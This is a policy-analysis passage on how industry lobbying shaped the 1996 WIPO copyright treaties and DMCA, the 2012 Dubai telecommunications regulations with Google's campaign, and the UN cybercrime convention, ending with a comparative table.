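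Lehman admitted as the conference opened that the treaty would probably fail. Schiesel attributed its defeat to objections from other countries, and Arnold & Porter's *The New WIPO Copyright and Phonograms Treaties* (1996) notes that delegates never took up its substance. The American scientists' letters may have made the administration less willing to fight for it, but foreign opposition alone would probably have stopped it.

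Samuelson concluded in "The U.S. Digital Agenda at WIPO" (1997) that the final Copyright Treaty fit traditional American copyright principles much better than the administration's first proposals had.

### The Digital Millennium Copyright Act

The Digital Future Coalition hoped that such general wording would make new US legislation unnecessary. But in a message that the U.S. Senate (1997) printed with the two treaties, Clinton wrote that carrying them out required new legislation. The administration's bills dealt with digital locks and electronic labels that identify a work's owner. Other members of Congress wanted to add rules on online services and fair use.

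The administration needed the carriers' consent. Greenstein recalled that AT&T, MCI and the other big telephone companies "could stop the bill in its tracks". In April 1998 the carriers settled with the copyright owners. They stopped fighting the ban on breaking digital locks, and in return the law limited their liability for what their customers did.

Those limits became section 512 of the US Copyright Act. A company that only transmits data at its customers' request is generally not liable for damages. A service that stores customers' files is protected if it removes material when a copyright owner complains. The customer can object, and the service can then restore the material unless the owner sues. Section 512 was much more detailed than the agreed statement in Geneva, and it settled how to treat stored files, which the treaty had left open.

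Copyright owners did not see the bargain as a victory, and Lehman called the carriers' protection a major thorn in their side. In exchange, section 1201 banned breaking locks that control access to works and trading in tools for breaking them. The treaty did not require a rule this strict, since it let states permit lawful uses of locked works. Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in October 1998. In *Statement on Congressional Action on Digital Millennium Copyright Legislation*, President Clinton (1998) presented the act as the means of carrying out the treaties. The administration got its ban on devices through national law after failing to get it into the treaty.

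### Who still depended on allies

Because the industries disagreed, negotiators heard information that copyright owners had little reason to offer. Carriers explained that a rule on temporary copies could apply to every telephone line, and device makers explained how a ban on lock-breaking tools could cover ordinary products. As the theory of opposed advisers predicts, delegates who heard both sides learned more than they would have from either one. But Nimmer noticed that both camps argued almost entirely about money, and that delegates heard very little about copyright's effect on free expression or culture.

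Users and libraries gained some treaty language. The preamble recognizes the need to balance authors' rights with the public interest, particularly education and research, and an agreed statement lets states create new exceptions for digital networks. States may use these provisions to help users but are not required to, whereas they must grant authors the new rights.

When the carriers settled in 1998, the libraries lost their strongest allies. Other companies in the Digital Future Coalition began negotiating exceptions for themselves, and for the first time their meetings with copyright owners excluded the nonprofit groups. Jonathan Band, a lawyer for the computer companies, said everyone understood that each member would drop out once it had its own exception. Libraries won the right to break a digital lock when deciding whether to buy a work. They also won a review every three years,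 in which people can ask for a waiver if the ban on breaking locks hampers their lawful work. A waiver allows people to break a lock but not to sell tools for doing it.

The legal scholar Jessica Litman concluded that the coalition had failed to win any substantial concessions. Bello and Aufderheide disagree, partly because the three-yearly review has since changed how the law works more than any other clause has. Both judgments are reasonable, since the review was a small concession in 1998 and became useful only later.

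Scientists did better because they found new allies. In 1998 the House of Representatives added a database right to the copyright bill. Newspapers realized they might have to pay sports leagues for statistics, and financial firms such as Bloomberg feared losing access to data. Yahoo and the US Chamber of Commerce also joined the opposition. That August the Commerce Department told the Senate that any database right should have minimal effect on noncommercial research, and the Senate removed the provision.

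Film actors had no large company on their side in 1996. The draft of the performers' treaty would have covered them, but Hollywood studios did not want actors to gain rights over finished films. The Senate committee reported that the United States argued strongly against including them and prevailed. US officials, however, told lobbyists in Geneva that they had reluctantly agreed to include actors before France withdrew its own proposal, perhaps to protect its limits on foreign films. In either case, the treaty left film performances out, and governments did not adopt a separate agreement on them until 2012.

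## The 2012 telecommunications conference: Google's campaign against new internet rules

In the 1996 copyright talks, telephone companies argued that they merely carried other people's data. By 2012 the main European operators wanted a treaty to support their demand that the companies sending the data pay them. Google, which owned YouTube and would have been one of the largest payers, opposed them at the World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT-12), held in Dubai from 3 to 14 December 2012. Google lobbied US officials and also asked internet users around the world to object in public.

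### The 1988 regulations

The conference met to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty that ITU members adopted in 1988 and which took effect in 1990. The regulations contain general principles for international telephone service and a method for operators to settle accounts with each other. When someone in Paris calls Dakar, the French operator charges the caller and pays the Senegalese operator for completing the call. In 1988 most operators were state monopolies. By 2006, when the ITU's members decided to hold the conference, many governments had privatized their operators and let in competitors.

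The internet had meanwhile grown without a payment treaty, and networks relied on private contracts instead. Small networks usually pay a larger one to connect them to everyone else. Networks of similar size often exchange traffic without charge, which the industry calls peering.

### The operators' plan to make senders pay

The European Telecommunications Network Operators' Association (ETNO) sent its plan to the ITU group preparing the conference in June 2012. *ITRs Proposal to Address New Internet Ecosystem* (2012), which ETNO issued that September, explains the plan. Most internet traffic travels on a "best effort" basis, meaning that networks forward data as well as they can but guarantee nothing. The plan would also require governments to "facilitate" connections with guaranteed quality. Operators would negotiate compensation for the traffic they carried, based where appropriate on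 the principle of "sending party network pays".

ETNO argued that traffic had become lopsided. Between 10 and 15 companies originated more than 70 percent of incoming traffic, and video already made up almost half of world traffic. Advertising money went mainly to content companies, while operators paid for new cables and equipment. ETNO compared peering to barter, which makes sense only while both sides receive about the same value. It denied wanting a subsidy or more regulation and said nobody would lose ordinary internet service.

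The comparison with telephone calls is weak because Google's side would pay for data that the viewer requested. When a viewer in Dakar watches a YouTube video, nearly all the data flow from Google to the viewer's operator, which the viewer already pays for internet access. A charge could also make poorer customers unprofitable. If a viewer cost a content company $2 a month in charges and earned it $1 in advertising, the company would have a reason to stop serving the viewer's country.

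BEREC (2012), the body of European Union telecoms regulators, warned that ETNO's plan could harm consumers, disrupt access to content and widen the digital divide. Its view carries particular weight because its members regulated ETNO's companies and did not depend on either side for their facts. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, objected that the proposal could replace unregulated contracts with a regulated system. ETNO insisted that it only wanted a reference point for commercial negotiations, but operators could already ask for payment in those negotiations without a treaty.

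The operators had better access to the preparations than Google did. Many were Sector Members of the ITU, which Google had never joined, and ETNO could submit its paper directly to the preparatory group. The group's chairman, Alexander Kushtuev, also represented the Russian operator Rostelecom in Switzerland, according to the address on a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2012).

ETNO still needed a government to propose its wording at the conference. Ermert (2012) reported in *Sources* on 19 October that European governments had left both the payment principle and the quality rules out of their joint proposal. Google's public campaign began a month later, so it cannot have caused that decision. Operators in developing countries also wanted payment from senders, so the idea still had support when the conference opened.

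### What governments proposed

Several governments had aims that had little to do with operators' revenue. Intellectual Property Watch's *WCIT* (2012) reports that Russia wanted a new chapter on the internet that would have given governments equal roles in assigning internet names and numbers, a job largely done by a private body in California under contract to the US government. The chapter would also have given states some responsibility for the security and reliable operation of "national Internet segments". China and Arab states had made similar complaints about the existing system.

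African and Arab states and Russia also supported new articles on network security and spam. Some Arab proposals would have let a government know which route its traffic took between countries. This could help detect telephone billing fraud, but it would also help a government that wanted to control the routes.

One dispute was over which companies the new rules would cover. The 1988 rules applied to state telephone administrations and to "recognized" private operators. Some states wanted the new text to cover all "operating agencies", a term broad enough that companies like Google feared it would include them.

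### Google's campaign

Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols in the 1970s and later joined Google, began the public case against the revision. In May 2012 he wrote an opinion article in the *New York Times* and testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. He was an authority on the technology, but he also worked for a company with an interest in the result.

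Google's "Take Action" page followed in the third week of November, less than two weeks before the conference. Weiss (2012), in *Google Taking Its Fight for Internet Freedom to the Public*, quoted its main claims:

- Some governments wanted to use a closed-door meeting to increase censorship and regulate the internet.
- Some proposals could let governments censor legitimate speech or cut off internet access.
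- Other proposals would make services such as YouTube, Facebook and Skype pay "new tolls" to reach people across borders.
- Only governments had a voice at the ITU, and the conference and its proposals were confidential.

Visitors to the site could add their names in support of a "free and open" internet. According to *Google #FreeAndOpen* by Stamen, a design firm that worked on the site with two other agencies, each supporter appeared almost immediately as a circle on a world map. The map was available in 23 languages and encouraged people to share it on social media.

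Public mobilization lets a firm influence a treaty without becoming an observer or finding a government to adopt its wording. It raises the political risk of signing for governments that answer to voters. Internet companies had seen this work in January 2012, when about 7,000 sites went dark in protest and the US Congress shelved two copyright bills. The method is better suited to opposing a treaty than to drafting one, because millions of people cannot agree on the wording of a clause. It also has little influence on governments that don't depend on free elections, including some that were asking for more control over the internet in Dubai.

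### Contacts with US officials

Most of what is known about Google's private lobbying comes from emails that the Google Transparency Project published in August 2016. *Google Pulled White House Strings to Kill Telecom Treaty*, the project's article, which now appears under the name Tech Transparency Project, is openly hostile to the company. Oracle, which was suing Google over the Java programming language, confirmed that month that it helped fund the project. The emails are useful evidence, but the article's interpretation of them needs more caution.

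The emails show that Commerce Department officials arranged meetings with Google's conference team in November and December 2011, about a year before the conference. One official wrote in a December email that Cerf would be meeting the commerce secretary about the two copyright bills, "among other things". The article treats this meeting as part of the treaty lobbying, but the email alone does not establish that.

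The US delegation had more than 125 members, most of them from companies and civil society. Four worked for Google, more than for any other US company. On 5 December one of them, Ross LaJeunesse, Google's head of international relations, asked fellow delegates to press India and South Korea on ETNO's proposal and on the term "operating agencies". Delegates might expect such a request to come from a diplomat.

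On 11 December LaJeunesse complained to David Edelman, a White House adviser on the internet, that the State Department might accept a compromise. Edelman replied the next day that he understood Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, had personally phoned Secretary of State Hillary Clinton's office, which he described as "an impressive show of force". LaJeunesse answered, "hey, i don't mess around". The exchange shows that Google had access to officials and put pressure on them, but not what Clinton's office did about the call.

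### Checking the claims

Google's warning about regulation was well founded because Russia had proposed an internet chapter. Its claim about censorship went further than the proposal's text. The chapter could have strengthened governments' case for controlling networks at home, but they already had broad powers. The ITU's constitution, a treaty that overrides the regulations, has long let members cut off private communications that threaten state security or break national law.

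Google overstated the likelihood of tolls. ETNO's wording applied the payment principle only "where appropriate" and through negotiated contracts, so it would not have "required" YouTube to pay. Many regulators had already rejected the plan, and the day after Google's campaign began to attract attention, Intellectual Property Watch wrote that the plan looked unlikely to be adopted.

Google overstated its complaint that only governments had a voice. Only governments could vote, but Google's own staff were about to attend as US delegates. Its complaint about secrecy was fairer. *The Google campaign* (Ntoko, 2012), written by an ITU official, pointed out that the ITU had published the main input document and that states could share the rest with their citizens. Some states did not, and in June two researchers at George Mason University had set up a website, WCITLeaks, where people could read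 documents that members would not release.

The ITU answered Google on 23 November with *The Google campaign* (2012), in which its spokesman Paul Conneally wrote that existing treaties protected free expression and that nothing agreed in Dubai could change the ITU's mandate over the internet. He also regretted that Google had not become a member, which would have let it join the preparations in its own right. His legal points were sound but limited, and he avoided Russia's proposal, which plainly concerned internet governance regardless of the ITU's mandate.

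### Groups with their own objections

Digital rights groups had been complaining for months before the campaign. In a letter Human Rights Watch published on 17 May, academics and advocates told the ITU that its preparations lacked transparency and left out people the treaty would affect. They wanted access to the drafts and a part in the talks, regardless of which clauses were adopted.

The French group La Quadrature du Net had a different worry, arguing in *ETNO contribution to WCIT* that guaranteed quality for some traffic would end net neutrality, the principle that networks treat all data alike. This objection was meant to protect users against operators, and it would apply equally if a large content company paid for faster delivery that its smaller rivals could not afford.

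The Tech Transparency Project found that every civil society delegate on the US team came from an organization with financial support from Google. These delegates included one from Access Now, whose account of the conference appears below. The finding deserves some weight, but the evidence for one delegate was past Google funding of an association she advised, and the count does not cover groups outside the delegation. The funding may have helped organizations attend, but it does not show that Google supplied their opinions, which many had expressed earlier.

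### What the conference adopted

Russia, China and several Arab states circulated a joint text about the internet during the conference and then withdrew it. Delegates never accepted a right to payment from senders. The table compares the main proposals with the result.

| Subject | Proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The sender's network pays, where appropriate | No such principle |
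| Quality | Guaranteed-quality internet connections | A general duty to cooperate on satisfactory service, much as in 1988 |
| Firms covered | All "operating agencies" | "Authorized" agencies that serve the public |
| Security | New duties on states | States should endeavor to keep networks secure and robust |
| Spam | New duties on states | States should endeavor to limit unsolicited bulk messages |
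| Routing | Governments may know the route | Operators agree on routes among themselves |
| Internet governance | A new chapter | No chapter, but a non-binding resolution |

The regulations also state that they do not address the content of telecommunications, as the law firm Asters noted in *Amendments To International Telecommunications Regulations* (2013). This partly answered the fear of censorship. Critics replied that the article on bulk messages could still serve as an excuse for censorship, because a government has to look at messages to decide which are spam.

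The non-binding resolution declared that all governments should have an equal role in international internet governance and asked the ITU's secretary-general to keep the organization active in that area. Western delegations objected to its content and to how the chairman had secured it, by asking for a show of support late at night and then treating the resolution as adopted.

On 13 December African states asked to add a sentence to the preamble on every state's right of access to international telecommunication services. Iran called for a vote, which the ITU normally avoids, and the sentence passed by 77 votes to 33. The United States announced that evening that it would not sign the treaty. According to Access Now's *Brief on Outcome of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013), 89 states had signed by February 2013 and 55 had not. Those that refused included Canada,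 Japan, Australia and most of Europe. The brief concluded that delegates had left out the proposals most threatening to an open internet, but that some remaining provisions could support greater government authority.

The treaty took effect in 2015 among the states that joined it, so the Tech Transparency Project article's claim that it collapsed is wrong.

### Did the campaign cause the US refusal?

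The US position predated the "Take Action" page. In 2005 the Commerce Department declared that it would keep its role in overseeing the internet's naming system. The House of Representatives voted 414 to 0 on 2 August 2012 to oppose international control of the internet, and the Senate agreed in September. Terry Kramer, the head of the US delegation, also rejected ETNO's plan before the conference. *Google Asks People To Speak Out Against ITU's Attempt To Takeover Internet*, a Techdirt article sympathetic to the campaign, observed that nearly everyone in the United States, including telephone companies, was already on the same side.

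The evidence fits persuasion less well than it fits Hall and Deardorff's idea of lobbying as help for people who already agree. Google had been meeting officials since November 2011, so it could have influenced the government's policy before the public heard about it. But it was asking the government to defend an arrangement under which the United States had unusual influence and its firms earned large profits.

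Google's pressure could have mattered most in the last days, when some diplomats apparently wanted a compromise. The emails show that the company worked against one, and the United States refused to sign the day after Edelman's reply about Schmidt's call. However, the internet resolution and the vote on access came in those same days and gave the government separate reasons to refuse. Fifty-four other states also did not sign, including European governments that Google's contacts in Washington did not control. The campaign probably made it harder for the United States to sign, but the government would very likely have refused a text with the resolution attached even without it.

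The United States' refusal to sign the treaty is a weak example of capture. The sender-pays rule had already failed by 13 December, so Google did not need the United States to stay out of the treaty to avoid the charges. Carpenter and Moss's first test also depends on an account of the public interest that others can check, and governments disagreed about what the public interest required.

### The regulations in 2026

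Two versions of the treaty now exist. States that joined the 2012 text apply it among themselves, while the 1988 text still governs their relations with states that refused. Since 2016, three successive expert groups have failed to agree on what to do about this. ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) records the disagreement in the last group, which finished in January 2026. Some members had surveyed operators in their region and found none that used the regulations. Others found operators in theirs that did, including through references in commercial contracts.

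The Russian operators Rostelecom and MegaFon joined in a submission to the group's last meeting. RCC's *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026), from the regional body that includes Russia and its neighbors, lists the options that the group sent to the ITU's members: suspending the discussion, reconvening the group or calling another world conference.

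The Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports open technical standards, opposed a new conference and warned against sender-pays proposals in its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026). On 7 November, two days before the ITU's main conference opened in Doha, African states submitted an amendment on how to review the regulations. The conference ended on 27 November. The next day, CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported that the ITU's closing announcement did not explain how members had settled the question, and that only authorized users could read the provisional text.

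## The cybercrime treaties: technology firms and rights groups on the same side

Google publicized its objections to the 2012 telecommunications rules. In the talks on a UN cybercrime treaty, Microsoft and other technology firms worked mainly as accredited observers, and human rights groups raised many of the firms' objections too. A cybercrime treaty defines which acts are crimes, and a loose definition can cover methods that security companies use every day. It also helps police obtain emails, account records and other electronic evidence, much of which private companies hold.

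Large technology firms receive demands for data from many governments, and obeying one country's demand can break another country's law. The firms knew this problem from experience, but few diplomats had seen it from the provider's side. However, governments did not depend on the firms for all their information, because they could ask their own police and prosecutors what evidence they needed and how often they failed to get it.

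### The Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization, opened the first treaty on cybercrime for signature in Budapest in November 2001. The drafters had started in 1997 and worked largely out of public view until they published a draft in April 2000. Industry groups then objected that providers might have to pay for storing and intercepting their customers' data, and might be liable for what customers did. Security specialists warned that an article on hacking tools could criminalize using such tools to test a network's defenses.

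The final text met some of these concerns. Police can make a provider help with surveillance only "within its existing technical capability", so the convention does not oblige providers to buy new equipment. Another clause exempts tools for authorized testing. The official commentary adds that a provider is not liable merely because a customer committed a crime on its system. The wording fits the objections, but governments may have chosen it for their own reasons, since they also needed secure networks. The UN treaty's drafters later copied the clauses on technical capability and authorized testing.

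### From the Russian proposal to the signing in Hanoi

Russia refused to join the Budapest Convention and wanted a UN treaty instead. Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* reports that Russia and 17 co-sponsors proposed the drafting committee that the General Assembly set up in 2019. Russia wanted a much broader treaty than the one it got. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* lists "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities" among the crimes Russia wanted to include.

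The committee discussed its first full text, the "zero draft", in August 2023. States failed to agree on a revised draft at what should have been the last session, in January and February 2024, and met again in New York from 29 July to 9 August. *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) reports that Iran forced votes there to remove some of the human rights safeguards and lost every vote. The committee then adopted the treaty, and the General Assembly approved it without a vote on 24 December 2024. The convention opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, and 72 states signed at the ceremony.

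### What Microsoft and the Tech Accord asked for

Microsoft and the Cybersecurity Tech Accord sent the committee detailed papers. Microsoft's *Cybercrime Convention Negotiations*, written for the August 2023 session, proposed new wording for dozens of clauses. The following January, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord (2024), which by then represented more than 170 companies, complained that states had largely ignored its advice and made the draft worse. Microsoft's paper for the last session, also titled *Cybercrime Convention Negotiations*, gave a shorter list of "minimum necessary changes".

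Technology firms and rights groups both wanted a treaty about crimes that could not exist without computers, such as breaking into a network or spreading ransomware, and supported faster police cooperation on those crimes. The table compares four of their demands with the final text in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025).

| Demand | What the firms proposed | Final text | Result |
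|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow list of crimes | Police powers and cooperation only for crimes that the treaty defines | A short list of crimes, but powers and cooperation that go far beyond it | Partly won |
| Protection for security researchers | Criminal intent as a required part of each crime | States may require such intent; an optional measure recognizes researchers | Partly won |
| Limits on data access and secrecy | No real-time surveillance; rights to challenge demands and notify users | Surveillance and secrecy remain; wording on data held abroad is gone | Partly won on access, lost on secrecy |
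| No power over technical staff | Delete Article 28(4) | Article 28(4) remains | Lost |

### The list of crimes

Articles 7 to 17 define the treaty's crimes: hacking, interception, damage to data or systems, hacking tools, computer-related forgery and fraud, child sexual abuse material, grooming, the sharing of intimate images without consent, and money laundering. The list is longer than the firms wanted because it includes crimes that existed before computers, such as fraud and child abuse, but it is far shorter than Russia's. The articles also use the word "cybercrime", as the firms had asked, instead of the broader "use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes".

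The firms failed to narrow the treaty's police powers. The zero draft let states use those powers for any crime committed with a computer, and to collect electronic evidence of any crime. Microsoft proposed deleting the first clause and limiting the second to crimes in the treaty, but both remain in Article 23. Cooperation between countries also covers electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

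A state that punishes insults to its president with five years in prison could ask another member for a critic's emails. The other government may refuse because the insult is not a crime under its own law, or because it has substantial grounds to think the aim is to punish someone for political opinions. But it doesn't have to refuse, and two governments that both punish such insults could help each other. Article 6 rules out reading the convention as permission to suppress free expression, though the article would be hard to enforce against two willing governments.

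The right to refuse requests that target people for their opinions, religion or ethnic origin resembles a New Zealand proposal that the Tech Accord had supported. Microsoft also welcomed safeguards in the 2024 draft that Canada and New Zealand had proposed. The firms' support may have helped, but governments wrote these clauses and defended them against opposition from Iran.

### Security researchers

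Security researchers look for flaws in computer systems, sometimes without asking the owner first, and report them. A researcher might notice that changing one digit in a hospital's web address opens another patient's file. Article 7 requires members to criminalize intentional access to a system "without right", which could include that test. It also allows a state to limit the crime to cases that meet certain conditions, such as dishonest intent.

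In 2023 Microsoft asked governments to make criminal intent part of the definition of unauthorized access. In 2024 it asked them at least to change "may" to "shall", which would have obliged states to require criminal intent. Governments made neither change, so a researcher's legal position depends on the country. Microsoft overstated the problem when it wrote that the draft criminalized unauthorized access "without exception", because the "may" it wanted changed already let states require intent.

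The Tech Accord also backed a proposal by El Salvador to encourage good-faith research. Article 53 of the final treaty lists recognizing researchers' contributions among the preventive measures states may take, but only "to the extent permitted" by national law. Microsoft had wanted to remove that kind of qualifier. The exemption for testing tools, carried over from the Budapest Convention, helps people who have the owner's permission, but researchers without it gained little beyond the mention in Article 53.

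### Access to data and secrecy

The treaty requires members to give their police the power to have data preserved, to order people to hand data over, and to collect data in real time. Real-time collection covers both the content of messages and traffic data, which show who contacted whom and when. In 2023 and again in 2024, Microsoft asked for both articles on real-time collection to be deleted.

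Microsoft argued that live collection of traffic data was "technically not feasible" because such data are recorded after the event. Delegates had good reason to check that claim with their own police, since investigators in many countries had long obtained traffic data live from telephone companies, and the Budapest Convention had provided for it from 2001. Microsoft's description may fit the way a cloud service keeps its logs, but it does not fit every network. Governments kept both articles.

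The firms also wanted the right to challenge a demand, to tell customers about it unless that would harm an investigation, and to publish how many demands each state made. The treaty grants none of these rights. It requires members to make providers keep real-time surveillance secret and sets no time limit on that secrecy. National law sets how long providers must keep orders to preserve stored data secret. Article 24 calls for safeguards such as review by a judge or another independent body, but only "as appropriate". A country can still let providers challenge demands in court.

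The firms did better on data held abroad. The revised draft of early 2024 would have let one state ask another for data "in the possession or control" of a provider based in the second state, wherever the data were stored. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord wanted that wording removed from three articles, because a provider might have to hand over data from a third country without that country's knowledge. The final articles cover only systems or communications in the territory of the state that receives the request.

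That change closely matches the Tech Accord's paper, but governments worried about their sovereignty had the same reason to want it. It also achieves less than it appears to, because Article 27 lets police order anyone in their country to hand over stored data that the person controls, and does not require the data to be in that country. Police can also make a provider that offers services there identify its subscribers, even if the provider is based elsewhere.

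### Technical staff

Article 28(4) lets the authorities order anyone who knows how a computer system works, or how its data are protected, to provide, "as is reasonable", the information they need for a search. Microsoft feared that police would press an individual engineer to defeat encryption or other access controls without the employer's knowledge, and wanted the employer and its executives to answer such demands instead. In 2024 it added that a state could use the clause on a foreign IT specialist traveling there.

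Governments kept the clause and may have widened it. According to Microsoft's 2023 paper, the zero draft covered people with "special knowledge" of a system, but the final text requires only "knowledge".

Microsoft and the Tech Accord warned that people could be forced to disclose information to foreign states in secret. This went beyond the text, since Article 28's power to compel disclosure supports searches of systems in the state's own territory, and the article itself imposes no secrecy. But their worry was reasonable, because cloud systems in different countries often share a design, and what an engineer reveals about one server could help a hostile government break into others. Requiring the company to provide the information would have spared its employees the pressure and given police what they needed in most cases, except where the company itself was a suspect.

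### The alliance with rights groups

Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a US digital rights group) and many other organizations campaigned against the same parts of the drafts as the firms, but for different reasons. The rights groups were concerned that vague definitions of crime can put journalists in prison and that secret orders stop suspects from defending themselves. The firms were concerned that vague definitions leave providers unsure whether a demand is lawful and that secret orders can make customers trust them less.

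The alliance helped both sides. Firms could describe how data requests worked and where laws conflicted, which few rights groups knew firsthand. Rights groups had no sales at stake, so a delegate who suspected that a company was raising privacy concerns to avoid costs could hear the same point from a group with less to gain. In its January 2024 paper, the Tech Accord twice called its positions "remarkably aligned" with those of other participants. This was the Tech Accord's own assessment, but Walker and Oliveira also found that the final text left most outside participants uneasy, chiefly because autocratic governments might use it to obtain data for repression.

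Technology firms and rights groups both leaned towards less government access, so by Krishna and Morgan's reasoning, agreement among so many observers was less informative than it seemed. Governments and their police argued for more access. Neither the firms nor the rights groups were well placed to speak for a fraud victim whose case had collapsed because the evidence was in another country.

### Why Microsoft preferred no treaty

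In its 2024 paper, Microsoft told governments that "no outcome is better than a bad outcome" and that it could not support signing or ratifying the draft UN cybercrime treaty. It argued that states still disagreed about the treaty's purpose, that a UN text would lend legitimacy to secret surveillance, and that a clause allowing supplementary protocols would let states add more crimes later. The Budapest Convention already had 75 parties and had invited 18 more states to join, so Microsoft thought governments should expand that instead.

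The comparison with Budapest is weaker than Microsoft made it sound. The Budapest Convention also provides for real-time surveillance, requires providers to keep it secret, and lets police order people who know a system to explain it. Its members can use their powers to collect electronic evidence of any crime. Its cooperation rules also cover less serious crimes, so the UN treaty is narrower in that respect.

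The Cybersecurity Tech Accord made a better argument, that like-minded countries had adopted the Budapest Convention with a 60-page commentary, checks based on the rule of law and a system for reviewing members' conduct. The UN treaty is open to every state, and the same powers are more dangerous if members include governments that jail their critics. On this view, the firms' real objection was to who would use the powers and with what oversight.

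Microsoft could also accept the talks failing, because it would have kept handling requests under existing laws. That made its threat to oppose the treaty believable, but gave the treaty's supporters a reason to discount its drafting advice. A government that badly wanted a treaty could suspect that some of the "minimum" changes would leave little worth signing.

### Where the firms' interests and the public's differed

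On several points, the firms' interest in lower costs and fewer legal risks matched the public interest. Clear definitions of crimes protect users as well as providers. Systems are safer when researchers can report flaws without fear. A court that hears a provider's challenge may stop an abusive demand before it harms anyone.

Other proposals served the firms better than the public:

- Microsoft wanted protection from liability for anything a company did in good faith to carry out the treaty. If a provider gave a dissident's messages to the police under an abusive order, that protection could have blocked the dissident's claim for damages. The firms also wanted protection for refusing an order that would make them break another country's law, which would have helped users. The final text includes neither.
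- Both wanted police to take their demands to "data custodians", usually the organization that used a cloud service, before the cloud company. This can be quicker, and it would reduce the cloud company's workload. But if the customer is the suspect, it may learn of the investigation and destroy the evidence. The final treaty still speaks of service providers.
- Both wanted to limit cooperation to the crimes defined in the treaty. That would have excluded messages between kidnappers or human traffickers, unless their conduct also fell under one of the listed crimes.
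- In 2024 Microsoft asked that states notify a third country in advance whenever someone sought data on a person living there. That could expose spying on foreigners, but it could also alert a government that was sheltering the suspect.

The firms lost most of what they asked for, and governments chose the final wording, so this was not industry capture. But the firms' proposals show why delegates could not assume that every demand made in the name of users was meant to benefit users.

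### The case of the states that wanted a treaty

Police in many countries have no quick, dependable way to obtain electronic evidence from abroad. According to *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026), an opinion article in the Dominican newspaper Diario Libre, private providers in other countries often hold the evidence, a suspect can delete it with one click, and formal requests for legal assistance usually take too long.

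The treaty offers a faster process. Police in one member state who are investigating an online scam with records in another can ask that country's contact point, which must be available day and night, to have the data preserved. The data must be kept for at least 60 days while the police prepare a formal request. For the preservation step alone, the other state generally cannot require that the act be a crime under its own law. If the two countries have no legal assistance treaty, the convention supplies the procedure. It also asks richer members to consider giving other members training and equipment.

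The Budapest Convention offers much the same procedure, but a country that did not help draft it needs an invitation to join and must accept rules that others wrote. Supporters of the UN treaty see it as a chance for developing countries to shape the rules. VietnamPlus' *Hanoi Convention puts Vietnam at forefront of cybercrime fight*, from the state news agency, makes that argument at length, though Vietnam hosted the signing and so had an obvious reason to praise the result.

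The states that opposed a narrow treaty had a strong argument on evidence, because a murder suspect's messages are as hard for police to obtain from abroad as a hacker's, and only a broad rule covers both. Their case was weaker on secrecy and researchers. The treaty could have required secrecy orders to expire and protected people who report security flaws in good faith, and police could still have preserved a scammer's records quickly.

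### The treaty in 2026

By early November 2026, 95 states had signed the treaty and three had ratified it, according to Diario Libre. It needs 40 ratifications and takes effect 90 days after the 40th. Carl Thayer, an Australian specialist on Vietnam, told VietnamPlus earlier in the year that the treaty could reach that number before signing closes on 31 December, but that now looks very unlikely. Until the treaty takes effect, police cannot use its contact points or preservation rules. The Budapest Convention is still gaining members, and Kazakhstan deposited its ratification in October.

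Indonesia signed the UN treaty in September. *Indonesia signs UN treaty to combat, prevent cybercrime* (Lai, 2026) lists online gambling among the crimes the treaty is meant to address. The treaty does not define gambling as a crime, but members could cooperate on evidence of it where it carries a long enough sentence. The firms had warned about this kind of breadth.

Governments are already discussing a protocol that would add crimes to the convention, as Microsoft feared. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes the proposals. China wants the protocol to cover false information spread with AI, and possibly to make advertising, technical support and payment companies liable if they knew or should have known that criminals used their services. Russia's draft again includes extremism and adds a general clause for other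 harmful acts committed through computer systems. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in the law before anyone creates new crimes.

A protocol binds only the states that join it, and the treaty's conference can consider one for adoption only once the convention has at least 60 parties. This threshold gives the firms time to object, although states are still negotiating a Mexican proposal on the terms for outside participants at the conference, including how long accreditation lasts and when observers may speak.

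## What decided whether industry knowledge improved a treaty

Governments refused most of the detailed advice that technology firms gave the cybercrime negotiators, but they adopted several ideas from chemical manufacturers, whose advice on inspections for the chemical weapons treaty was equally detailed. The quality of the advice alone cannot explain this difference.

Industry knowledge improves a treaty when it leads to wording that serves the treaty's declared purpose better than the wording it replaced. A treaty can fail for reasons unrelated to its wording, so the table lists changes to the text separately from the treaty's outcome.

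| Talks | What the firms knew | Threat to their main product | Who could contradict them | Main channels | Change in the text | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Which chemicals are traded in bulk; how plants keep records | None, but secrets at risk | Government teams at trial inspections | US officials; industry forum in Geneva | Limits on inspections; more plants covered | In force since 1997 |
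| Biological weapons | How plants grow microbes; what strains and records reveal | None, but secrets and reputations at risk | Arms control researchers; teams on practice visits, but not at US drug plants | Trade association lobbying in Washington | Shorter, milder visits, perhaps for other reasons | US rejection in 2001 |
| Seabed mining | Where nodules lie; what mining costs | Yes, through limits on access and output | MIT cost model; a few state surveys | Congress; US delegation; later, sponsoring states | No output ceiling or forced technology sales after 1994 | In force without the US; no mining rules yet |
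| Climate | Methane leaks; storage sites; credit baselines | Yes | Climate scientists; independent leak measurements | US Senate; oil-exporting states; national delegations | Part of the carbon market article; little else traceable | All three treaties took effect; US never ratified Kyoto |
| Digital copyright | How networks and recorders copy data | Not for copyright owners; new liability for carriers and device makers | The opposing industry | Observers in Geneva; US delegation | No article on temporary copies; looser rule on digital locks | In force since 2002 |
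| Telecommunications | Traffic flows and network costs | New charges for Google; new income for operators | The opposing industry; EU regulators | US delegation; public campaign; ITU membership | No sender-pays rule, which was already failing | Two versions in force |
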